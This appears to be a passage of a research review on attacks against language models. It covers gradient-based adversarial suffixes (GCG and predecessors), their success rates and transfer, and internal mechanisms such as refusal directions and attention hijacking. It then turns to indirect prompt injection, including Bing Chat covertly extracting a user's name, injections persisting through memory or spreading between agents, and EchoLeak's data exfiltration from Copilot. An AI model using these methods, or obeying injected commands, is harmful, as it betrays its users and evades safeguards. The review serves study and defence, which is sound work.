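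The next step shows how a search can miss a suffix that works. The suffix "river lamp", one swap away from the current suffix "apple lamp", has a loss of 0.1 and produces "Hello" 90% of the time. But the gradient again puts "lamp" on the shortlist for the first position, which would raise the loss to 4.1. At the second position the slope is now zero, so the gradient doesn't help choose a swap, and both possible swaps would raise the loss. A search that accepts only improvements, like the version of GCG in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026), would stop here. The original version moves to the best candidate in the batch even if it is worse than the current suffix, so it can escape some dead ends.

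A shortlist of two words would have included "river" and solved the problem. If the shortlist held all three words, the gradient would have no effect, and the search would be testing random swaps.

### Earlier searches

GCG recombined parts of earlier methods. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the way of estimating a swap's effect. The attack targeted a classifier that read news stories one character at a time and sorted them into four subjects. In one story, changing the last letter of "mood" changed the classifier's label from world news to science and technology. The search needed one forward and one backward run of the model to estimate the effect of every possible change, whereas an exact search would have needed a separate run for each. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even counting only errors made with at least 90% confidence.

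Each of those attacks worked on one story. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) averaged the gradient over a batch of examples to find short strings that would work on any input. Three words placed in front of film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. They also averaged the gradients of two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested the resulting words on a third model not used in the search. Its accuracy also fell to almost zero on pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first. A string found using the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, also made a version three times as large produce racist text.

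In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used a search to write better prompts than people could. Their aim was to learn what language models had picked up in training, not to attack them. The method uses the gradient to shortlist tokens, calculates the exact result for each one and keeps the best. With the words it found, the language model RoBERTa classified 91.4% of film reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt that the researchers wrote by hand.

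*AutoPrompt* picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG tests replacements at all positions in the same step. This small difference had a large effect when Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of exact evaluations per step. In their hardest test, the model had to output a particular harmful string word for word. They ran each method once on each of 100 strings, which averaged 16 tokens, with a 20-token control input. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, two open chat models, while *AutoPrompt* succeeded on 25% and 3%. Both methods used the same models and the same number of control tokens, so the set of reachable outputs was the same. Someone who had tested Llama-2 only with *AutoPrompt* might have concluded that nearly all of these strings were unreachable.

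### One suffix for many requests and models

To find a suffix that works on many requests, Zou and colleagues gave each request its own target opening and summed the losses. They also summed the gradients used to build the shortlists. A token that exploits a peculiarity of one request lowers the loss for that request but may raise it for others, so the search tends to favour tokens that lower the loss for most requests. The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the requests so far. Zou and colleagues found this more effective than starting with the full set.

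A universal suffix is a stronger result than controllability because the same control input has to work from every starting state. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 others. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The Llama-2 figure is surprising because suffixes optimised for a single request worked in only 56% of cases. A universal suffix is also a solution for each request it works on, so finding a suffix for one request is easier, yet those searches succeeded less often. The two sets of test requests may have differed, but a gap this large suggests that many of the single-request searches got stuck before finding a suffix that worked.

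The same sum can include several models. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, and then on Vicuna and Guanaco together. They tested these suffixes on commercial models whose weights they did not have. The table gives the attack success rates on 388 requests.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
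| Request, with an instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two suffixes found on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix found on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Up to four suffixes tried in turn | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The PaLM-2 column is not comparable with the rest because that model's replies varied randomly, and Zou and colleagues counted a success if any of eight complied. Elsewhere in the paper they give 53.6% for GPT-4, which differs from the figure in their detailed results. They suggest that the GPT models may have been more vulnerable because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's output.

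Adding control tokens did not always raise the success rate. When Zou and colleagues joined three suffixes into one, success on GPT-3.5 rose to 79.6%, but on GPT-4 it fell to 24.2% because the model more often replied that it did not understand. Success on the commercial models also fell in longer searches, rising during the first half of a run and then declining, even though the loss on the source models continued to fall slowly.

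These results are now of historical interest, since all five models date from 2023 or earlier. At the time, they showed that an attacker could find a suffix on a free model and use it on a commercial model whose weights the attacker didn't have.

### Forcing outputs other than compliance

Attackers may want more than compliance with a harmful request. Geiping and colleagues used GCG to force a wide range of outputs, mostly from Llama-2-7B-Chat, that were longer than the single tokens Bhargava and colleagues had targeted. They sampled 50 replies for each input and reported the average proportion of the target text that appeared in them, so their percentages are not attack success rates.

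In the simplest test, the target was an arbitrary 15-digit number. The model normally began with a sentence of agreement or refusal and gave the number a probability of practically zero. With 256 control tokens, it produced the number every time. In another test, the system prompt instructed a car dealer's chatbot never to give refunds, whatever the complaint. A customer's message with 64 control tokens made the model output a promise of a full refund and a request for bank details, with 100% overlap with the target text. A similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of the model reached 41% overlap.

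Geiping and colleagues also found universal strings that made the model repeat its system prompt, including prompts not used in the search. One string produced output that overlapped 90% with the system prompt, even though the prompt told the model to keep its instructions secret. Strings without letters worked about as well as strings of ordinary keyboard characters, so a control input need not closely resemble the output it produces.

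Two other attacks changed the length of the reply. A chat model ends its turn by producing a special token, and strings of 16 control tokens made Llama-2 produce it immediately, so the reply was empty. Another string raised the average reply length from 128 tokens to 6,019. The search for that string used a greeting repeated 24 times as its target. The model soon switched from the greeting to gibberish, but it did not stop.

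Longer targets generally needed more control tokens, and the number needed may grow faster than the length of the target. There are enough four-token strings to give every 15-digit number its own control input, so either most short strings do not have the necessary effect or the search fails to find those that do. Geiping and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations, and caution that the relationship between target length and the number of control tokens depends heavily on the quality of the search.

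GCG had trouble finding working inputs made only of invisible characters, and it could not push the model's internal values beyond the range the hardware can represent. In some successful attacks, the model produced the forced words and then text objecting to them. Geiping and colleagues conclude that free text input allows almost any outcome. Their evidence supports this for small open models of that time, provided the attacker has the weights, but it is much weaker for larger models.

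### Results on newer models

GCG remains a standard point of comparison. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses it to represent attacks that choose individual tokens. But Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) report in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that GCG's results on recent models are far weaker than those of 2023. They used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which agents handle email, bank payments, travel bookings and team messages. They made 80 pairs of user tasks and attackers' goals, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as sending an email.

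Hofer and colleagues compared two searches. Their version of GCG keeps the attacker's command fixed and chooses tokens before and after it, with the aim of getting the agent to produce a target sentence agreeing to act. The other method, tree of attacks with pruning (TAP), needs no access to the weights. A language model writes injections in ordinary English, a second model scores the agent's responses, and the search refines the most promising attempts. For each pair, they ran each search four times and tested every resulting injection six times.

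Hofer and colleagues found that on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, GCG succeeded in 23.0% of tests when optimised for one pair and 24.1% when optimised to work across tasks. The corresponding rates for TAP were 44.6% and 45.2%. On GPT-5, a frontier model at the time of the experiment, TAP's rates fell to 4.5% and 4.7%. GCG strings succeeded in less than 1% of tests on GPT-5, but the researchers had optimised those strings on the small open models because they had no access to GPT-5's weights.

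They also took GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models. For this test they chose 20 pairs on which the attack had succeeded at least once, so the rates for Qwen3-4B are higher than in the main experiment.

| Model | Optimised for one pair | Optimised across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
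| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% each | Below 2% each |

Model size explains only part of the decline. The strings still worked in about a quarter of tests or more on Qwen3-235B, which has almost 60 times as many parameters as the source model, but they largely stopped working on models from other companies. Hofer and colleagues conclude that differences in architecture and training matter more than size alone.

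### Fewer reachable outputs or a weaker search

Low success rates could mean that newer models have fewer harmful outputs within an attacker's reach, or that the outputs are reachable but the search does not find the strings that lead to them. The GCG results do not show which explanation is right for the larger models, because nobody ran GCG on those models in this study. If a string found by searching on Qwen3-4B fails on GPT-5, that does not show what a search on GPT-5 itself would find.

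Even on Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded almost twice as often as GCG on the same pairs, so GCG failed on many pairs where the attacker's action was reachable. Hofer and colleagues also replaced the gradient's shortlist with random tokens. On two of the four kinds of task, this random version succeeded in about 33% of tests, compared with about 25% for the normal version. If the gradient is no better than chance at choosing candidates, an attacker using GCG gains little from white-box access. *PIArena* (2026) also reports that an attack without access to the weights outperformed GCG at prompt injection.

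Part of the difficulty may be GCG's target. GCG makes the model more likely to produce an agreeable sentence, but as *Learning to Inject* (2026) points out, an injection succeeds only if the agent then calls the right tool with the right details. Hofer and colleagues tried targeting the exact tool call instead, but got worse results. Better searches can still make a large difference on an unchanged model. *TAO-Attack* (2026) compared a new gradient method for jailbreaks with an improved version of GCG on models with about 13 billion parameters. The new method raised success from 53% to 67% in one comparison and from 73% to 100% in another.

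TAP's results on GPT-5 are the clearest sign that the search matters. Injections meant to work across tasks succeeded in 0.4% of tests when GPT-5-mini wrote them and 4.7% when GPT-5 did. The target model was the same in both cases, so its reachable outputs had not changed. Repeating the search uncovered more of those outputs. At least one of the four searches produced a successful attack on 30% of the pairs, so the attacker's action was reachable in at least that many.

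There is also evidence that GPT-5 is harder to steer. The same search with the same attacking model did about ten times better on Qwen3-4B than on GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues found that GPT-5 tended to ignore commands to abandon the user's task, and often asked for more details instead of acting, even when the injection contained instructions not to. This helps defenders because attacks take more effort, but a stronger search might still succeed on some of the remaining 70% of pairs.

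Running GCG directly on a large open model such as Qwen3-235B, with steadily larger budgets, would be a better test. If success kept rising with the budget, the low success rates would mostly reflect the limits of the search. If success levelled off, and did so at the same rate for quite different search methods, that would strengthen the case that fewer outputs are reachable, but wouldn't prove it. Computing time is one obstacle, since a single GCG run for one pair took about an hour and a half on a powerful graphics processor even with the 4-billion-parameter models.

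## What a suffix changes inside the model

A gradient search can find a working suffix without showing why it works. Researchers have looked for explanations in refusal training, in the first words of a reply, and in the activations a model computes before it produces those words. They need a model's weights to read its activations, so most of the internal evidence on suffixes comes from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

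### What safety training leaves uncovered

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first, "competing objectives", is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In one attack, the researchers told GPT-4 to begin its reply with enthusiastic agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and text that opens with agreement rarely turns into a refusal. The attack stopped working when they changed the required opening to "Hello!". In another attack, they banned the phrases that refusals normally contain. When they reversed those rules, so that the prompt encouraged apologies, the model gave no harmful answers.

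The second reason is mismatched generalisation, meaning safety training covers fewer kinds of text than the model can understand. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had learned to read Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but they answered some encoded requests that they refused in plain English. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports newer evidence for this from attacks that combine several techniques.

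Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. At least one of their attacks worked on each of 32 requests from the companies' safety tests, and on over 96% of all the requests they tried. They counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate.

An adversarial suffix could exploit both weaknesses, since it makes an agreeable opening more likely and looks unlike ordinary safety training data. Many other strings also look unlike that data, but almost none of them undo a refusal. To explain why adversarial suffixes do, researchers have to look at what the model computes.

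### The first few tokens of a refusal

Refusals tend to begin in the same way. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the base version, which had no safety training, start each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Developers can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its first few words.

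Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's reply. They took two models, each in a version with safety training and a version without it, and fed both versions the same harmful answers one token at a time. The probabilities the two versions assigned to the next token differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. This is partly because people who write example replies for training do not begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. A model that opens with a refusal also rarely produces a harmful opening during training, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

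The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose training has cut the first probability to 0.001 but left the second at 0.9, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.0009. If a suffix raises the first probability to 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability of the whole answer rises to 0.45.

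Qi and colleagues supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer and let Llama-2-7B-Chat continue. The model produced harmful content in close to 0% of cases with no tokens supplied, 42.1% with five and 57.0% with 40. Newer training methods still vary in how far into a reply they work. In tests on three models in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard one at tokens 20 to 100.

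Suffixes do more than change the opening of the answer, however. Qi and colleagues trained the model further on examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer. The attack success rate when the first five tokens of the answer were supplied fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, but the rate for GCG suffixes on the same benchmark fell only from 36.5% to 18.4%. If suffixes worked only by changing the opening, the second rate should have fallen about as far as the first.

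### A direction for refusal

Activations are the values in the vectors that a transformer computes for each token. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They measured them at the template tokens between the user's message and the reply. The difference between the two averages is a vector they call the refusal direction.

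They tested whether this direction affects behaviour in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they erased the direction from the activations, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. For example, when asked for the physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not help because yoga might be dangerous.

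Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran each of 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the plain requests and for those with random strings. With the adversarial suffix, alignment with that direction fell to about the level of harmless requests.

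The researchers also examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. Each layer has several attention heads, which perform self-attention separately. These eight normally attend to the harmful request, but when the suffix was added, much of their attention shifted to it. The analysis covers one suffix on one small model, so it doesn't show that suffixes generally work this way.

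### How suffixes dominate the last positions

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) examined the same process on a larger scale in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B, each optimised for one request, and tried them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%.

To find out which connections mattered, they took 1,000 successful attacks and stopped later tokens from attending to the suffix, one group at a time. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked the template tokens before the reply, even if they forced the reply to start with "Sure". Blocking the opening words of the reply only occasionally had an effect. When they supplied a full sentence of agreement and blocked the template tokens, most suffixes still lost over 60% of their successes. The suffix therefore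 does more than produce the opening, which is consistent with Qi and colleagues' results after further training.

In the reverse experiment, the researchers paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same request, then copied the attention output at the template tokens from each successful run into the failed one. This made most of the failed attacks succeed.

Ben-Tov and colleagues measure a suffix's influence with a dominance score, the suffix's share of what attention adds to the last position before the reply. Suppose attention adds the vector (4, 0) at that position, the sum of (3, 1) from the suffix and (1, −1) from the request. The suffix's score is the dot product of (3, 1) and (4, 0), divided by the squared length of (4, 0). This gives 12/16, or 75%, and the request has the other 25%.

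GCG suffixes scored at least 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including handwritten commands to agree. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to score higher. The correlation was moderate (0.55 on Gemma2-2B and 0.62 on Qwen2.5-1.5B), and it persisted when the researchers looked only at attempts the model had refused.

Further tests suggest that a suffix's dominance helps it succeed. When the search also rewarded attention to the suffix, the average suffix on Gemma2-2B worked on 20.9% of requests instead of 11.2%. Weakening the strongest attention links into the template tokens cut GCG's success rate on three models from 60% to between 9% and 24%.

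### From the suffix to the first token

Together, these experiments support a single path from the suffix to a harmful answer. The table shows the main evidence for each step.

| Step | Evidence | Source | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The template tokens take in more from the suffix and less from the request | Blocking this attention makes attacks fail | Ben-Tov and colleagues | Gemma2-2B |
| The refusal direction weakens at the last position | A working suffix suppresses it, but random strings do not | Arditi and colleagues | Qwen 1.8B Chat |
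| The reply no longer opens with a refusal | Erasing the direction sharply reduces refusals | Arditi and colleagues | 13 chat models |
| The model continues into a harmful answer | Supplying a harmful opening has the same result | Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat |

The path as a whole is less certain than any one of its steps, because the evidence comes from different models and different suffixes. The position of the attack also matters. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) placed GCG tokens before the request. In successful attacks on Llama, most layers still attended mainly to the request while the model produced its answer, so an attack can undo a refusal without capturing attention in the later layers. A string placed before the request can also change the request's vectors, which a suffix cannot do.

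Researchers also disagree about what the refusal direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say that it could stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, and note that an earlier study led by Andy Zou found a harmfulness signal that suffixes barely changed. Their findings and Zou's could both be right if models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, which *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) supports. In that study, some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful, although persuasive prompts sometimes weakened the harmfulness signal too. In *HARC* (2026), the harmfulness and refusal directions diverged most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

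*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds evidence that a model can keep a signal of harm after it has begun to comply. When the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn were inserted partway through a harmful reply, the signal was clear at those tokens, and it grew clearer later in the reply. *From Stories to Features* (2026) found that GCG suffixes shift the last position towards features associated with generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a suffix simply makes a harmful request look harmless.

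Refusal may involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a distinct direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, though the directions share a common core. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. These results are consistent with the experiments on the 13 models, because changing one direction can be enough to alter the behaviour even if others contribute to it.

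### Why some suffixes transfer

The same measurements help predict which suffixes also work on requests they were not made for. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four models, then tested every suffix on the other 99 requests. This gave 990,000 request-suffix pairs per model.

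The researchers measured how strongly each request activates the refusal direction without a suffix, how far the suffix pushes the activations back along that direction, and how far it moves them at right angles to it. The table shows how each quantity predicts success when a statistical model includes all three. Each figure is the change in the log-odds of success for a one-standard-deviation increase in that quantity, so a positive number means success becomes more likely.

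| Quantity | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request's refusal signal | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Shift at right angles | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

The push is the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna. For a typical pair on Qwen, the fitted model gives a 2.9% chance of success, which rises to about 39% when the push is one standard deviation above average. On Llama 3.2, the same change raises the chance only from 0.14% to 0.41%. Similarity in meaning between the original and new requests predicts little.

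Ball and colleagues also transferred suffixes between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. From Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the push again had the largest coefficient, at 1.34. From Qwen to Llama 3.2, so few attacks succeeded that none of the three quantities was a significant predictor.

These results explain less about transfer than the coefficients suggest. The researchers measured the push after adding the suffix to the request, so it is an intermediate step in the attack whose outcome it predicts. It doesn't explain why a string found on one model would weaken refusal on another. Rewarding a larger push during the search on Llama 3.2 also helped only modestly, raising the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% at best.

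### Role markers or writing style

Plainly worded injections pose a different problem because the user could legitimately give the same command. There may be no refusal for the injection to suppress, and the outcome depends on who the model treats as the speaker.

Ye and colleagues tested how models represent who is speaking. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's activations. Because the text was the same each time, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a real conversation with gpt-oss-20b. On average, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% without any markers and 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as user text.

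They repeated the test with 200 conversations on four models of about 20 to 120 billion parameters. When they marked users' messages as tool results, the probe still gave them a 76–88% probability of being user text, and never more than 20% of being a tool result. In these models, writing style affected the probe far more than the markers did.

Style also affected behaviour. Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to harmful requests and wrote it in the style of the target model's own reasoning. Rewording the forged reasoning to remove that style, while keeping the argument, cut the attack success rate from 61% to 10%, with one submission per attack.

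For injections in web pages, they placed the same command in 212 different wrappers, some of which claimed the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the probe gave the command the lowest probabilities of being user text, and 70% of the time when it gave the highest. The relationship held after they accounted for the role each wrapper claimed.

Ye and colleagues used a probe that responds to style, which does not rule out a separate record of the role markers elsewhere in the activations. Their conclusion that role boundaries do not exist in the model's internal representations therefore goes further than their evidence. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) tested 25 models and found that some mark their own messages internally in a way that the template's formatting does not explain. Because that result concerns the models' own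 messages, it does not show that models can reliably distinguish a user's command from one in a web page.

The attention results do not apply directly to these injections. In Ben-Tov and colleagues' tests, handwritten commands had much lower dominance scores than GCG suffixes, so a plain command can probably succeed without dominating the last positions as much. Both kinds of attack change the activations from which the model produces its reply, but the experiments suggest that suffixes weaken the refusal signal, while injected commands lead the model to mistake their source. Neither team measured both changes on the same attacks, so it is unclear how often they occur together.

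## Prompt injection: commands hidden in what the model reads

An agent that mistakes a stranger's command for its user's may act on it before anyone notices. Suppose Mira has an agent that can read web pages and edit her calendar. She asks it when the town library opens on Saturday and tells it to schedule a visit. The library's page includes a public noticeboard, where a prankster has posted an instruction for any assistant reading the page to set a daily reminder to practise the kazoo. The table shows the context as it grows.

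| Step | Text added to the context | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 1. User goal | Find Saturday's opening time and add a visit to the calendar | Mira |
| 2. Tool call | A request for the library's page | Model |
| 3. Poisoned result | The opening hours, followed by the noticeboard with the kazoo note | Library and prankster |
| 4. Next model turn | A plan: the library opens at ten, and the page also requires a daily reminder | Model |
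| 5. Unwanted action | Two calendar entries, one for the visit and one for the kazoo | Model |
| 6. Tool result | Confirmation of both entries | Calendar software |

At step 3, a model that uses tool results only as information would take the opening time and ignore the note. The attack starts to work at step 4, when the model copies the command into its own plan. The context now contains the command twice, once in the prankster's words and once in the model's. Ye and colleagues' tests with forged reasoning suggest that models are especially likely to follow text written in the style of their own reasoning, so the copy may make the model less likely to drop the command. Step 5 changes Mira's calendar, and the change will remain after the chat is closed.

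The prankster wrote one note and never contacted Mira or her agent. That attack relied on Mira's request, but Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an injection may work without any direct input from the user. For example, an assistant that sorts incoming email automatically reads whatever strangers send.

### The attack as a function that rewrites data

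*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the attack in terms of two tasks, each with an instruction *s* and data *x*. The user wants the model to do the target task, with instruction *s*ᵗ and data *x*ᵗ, while the attacker wants it to do the injected task, with instruction *s*ᵉ and data *x*ᵉ. Without an attack, the application returns *f*(*s*ᵗ ⊕ *x*ᵗ), where *f* is the model and ⊕ joins two texts end to end.

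An attack is a function *A* that rewrites the data:

*x*′ = *A*(*x*ᵗ, *s*ᵉ, *x*ᵉ)

The application then returns *f*(*s*ᵗ ⊕ *x*′). The attack succeeds if the application completes the injected task instead of the target task. The attacker cannot change *s*ᵗ or the model.

In Liu and colleagues' main example, a hiring manager asks a language-model application whether a candidate has at least three years' experience with a programming tool. The candidate adds a line to his CV, perhaps in white letters on a white background, telling the model to print "yes". The manager's question is *s*ᵗ and the original CV is *x*ᵗ. The instruction to print is *s*ᵉ, and the word "yes" is *x*ᵉ.

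The simplest version of *A* adds the injected task to the end of the data. Other versions insert a claim before the injected task that the target task is finished or that the earlier instructions no longer apply. With GPT-4 in 2023, even the simplest version scored 0.62 out of 1 on how well the model performed the injected task, and adding a false claim of completion raised the score to 0.70.

Jacob and colleagues' definition, by comparison, requires only that the model depart from its task. Naming the injected task gives a tester something specific to check and separates the control input from the imposed state. However, *A* can overstate how much the attacker controls. The candidate writes his whole CV, but the prankster can add a note to the library's page without being able to change the opening hours.

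Because the definition says "instead of", a strict reading would not count the kazoo reminder as a successful attack, since Mira's agent finishes both tasks. A tester can avoid this problem by checking only whether the model did the injected task, which is what Liu and colleagues' score measures. The formula also describes a single run of the model on fixed data, while an agent runs the model many times, and the model's output determines what it reads next.

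### The first tests of indirect injection

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) tested planted commands on a mock chat application. They built it on OpenAI models, including GPT-4, and gave it tools for searching, reading pages, handling email and storing notes. They prepared all the content in advance, and the application could not reach real websites.

The researchers also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. They hid commands in their own web pages and opened the pages in Microsoft's browser, where Bing Chat could read them. One command told it to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher played the user and said he was a journalist. Bing Chat asked about his work and whether he used a pen name, then offered him a link with his name encoded in it.

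The command gave Bing Chat a goal but no method of persuasion. If the user did not give his name at first, Bing Chat kept pursuing the goal in later turns. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat's filters blocked some prompts when a user typed them into the chat, but that it accepted the same prompts from a web page.

Injections into GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, were less reliable. The researchers placed them in comments inside a software package. The injections worked in small examples but were much less effective in larger programs, where the software that assembled the context had more code to choose from.

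Greshake and colleagues published example conversations but no success rates. Their tests therefore show that an attack can produce the unwanted outputs, but not how often it would.

### Injections and suffixes as control inputs

Indirect injections and adversarial suffixes both steer a model through tokens that the attacker chooses, but they place different demands on him.

| | Adversarial suffix | Indirect injection |
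|---|---|---|
| Control input | A string found by search, often gibberish | Usually readable sentences, sometimes hidden from people by the page's formatting |
| Intended change | Remove a refusal | Add a task or replace the user's |
| What the attacker needs | For searches such as GCG, gradients from the target or a similar model | A place to write that the model will read |
| Who makes the original request | Usually the attacker | Usually an unsuspecting user |
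| Typical result | Text that the developer trained the model to withhold | Text or an action that uses the victim's access |

Greshake and colleagues argue that injection takes fewer resources and less technical skill than earlier attacks on machine learning, and almost no knowledge of the model. The prankster doesn't need gradients because the agent can already set reminders and he has no refusal to overcome.

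An attacker can combine the two techniques, as Hofer and colleagues did when they placed optimised tokens around a readable command. A suffix can also lead to actions if the target is an agent. Jailbreaking a simple chatbot only produces text for the attacker, but an injected agent may send a message or make a payment, depending on the permissions its developer and user have given it.

### How one input steers many steps

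Let *c*ᵢ be the context before the model's turn number *i*, *a*ᵢ the text that the model then produces, and *o*ᵢ the result that a tool returns. The next context is

*c*ᵢ₊₁ = *c*ᵢ ⊕ *a*ᵢ ⊕ *o*ᵢ

The kazoo note arrives in *o*₁, so it is part of *c*₂ and every later context until the software trims it. It can take effect on any of those turns, so a longer task gives the attacker more opportunities.

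The model's output also affects what it reads next. An attacker who can steer *a*₂ may be able to choose the page that supplies *o*₂. Greshake and colleagues describe a short injection that tells the model to fetch a longer one from somewhere else. A comment box that accepts only 50 tokens therefore limits *k* only for the first step.

Control engineers distinguish open-loop control, where someone fixes the inputs in advance, from closed-loop control, where the inputs depend on what the system does. The kazoo note is open-loop because the prankster gets no feedback after posting it. In one of Greshake and colleagues' tests, a compromised application contacted a mock attacker's server for new commands before it answered the user. This connection could let an attacker change the goal after the first injection. If the application also sent information back, the attacker could adjust later commands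 in response.

Memory can carry an injection from one conversation to the next. Greshake and colleagues had an injected model save part of the attack in its notes, then reset the application. It behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and then the saved text took effect again. Deleting the original conversation would not have prevented this. The weakness has persisted as products have changed. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, using methods that included poisoned memory.

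An injection can also spread between users' agents. In another test, the mock application read an email containing a command, looked up the user's address book and forwarded the command to the user's contacts. If those contacts have similar assistants, the message can spread like a computer worm. If each user had 50 contacts, it would reach more victims each round as long as, on average, more than one of the 50 had an assistant that forwarded it. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the forwarding but did not measure how far such a message would travel in practice.

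### EchoLeak and other attacks on real products

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email and places it in the context with the company's internal documents.

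The email contains an instruction for the model to put the most sensitive information it can find into the address of an image. When the answer appears, the employee's software tries to load the image, which sends the information to the attacker's server. The employee does not have to click anything or even open the email. The full attack also evaded Microsoft's injection detector and its restrictions on outside links and images.

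Copilot could not send emails on its own, so the attack relied on other software to act on Copilot's answer. A developer who considers only the tools a model can call may therefore underestimate what an attacker can do. Any program that loads an image, opens a link or runs code from the model's reply can increase the harm an attack causes.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft reported no known use of the attack against customers.

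Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from an AI system in commercial use, but researchers had already found a similar flaw in the same product. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack from February 2024 in which an email made Copilot collect information from the user's inbox and hide it in a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. The attacker received the information only if the user clicked the link, and EchoLeak's main advance was to remove that requirement.

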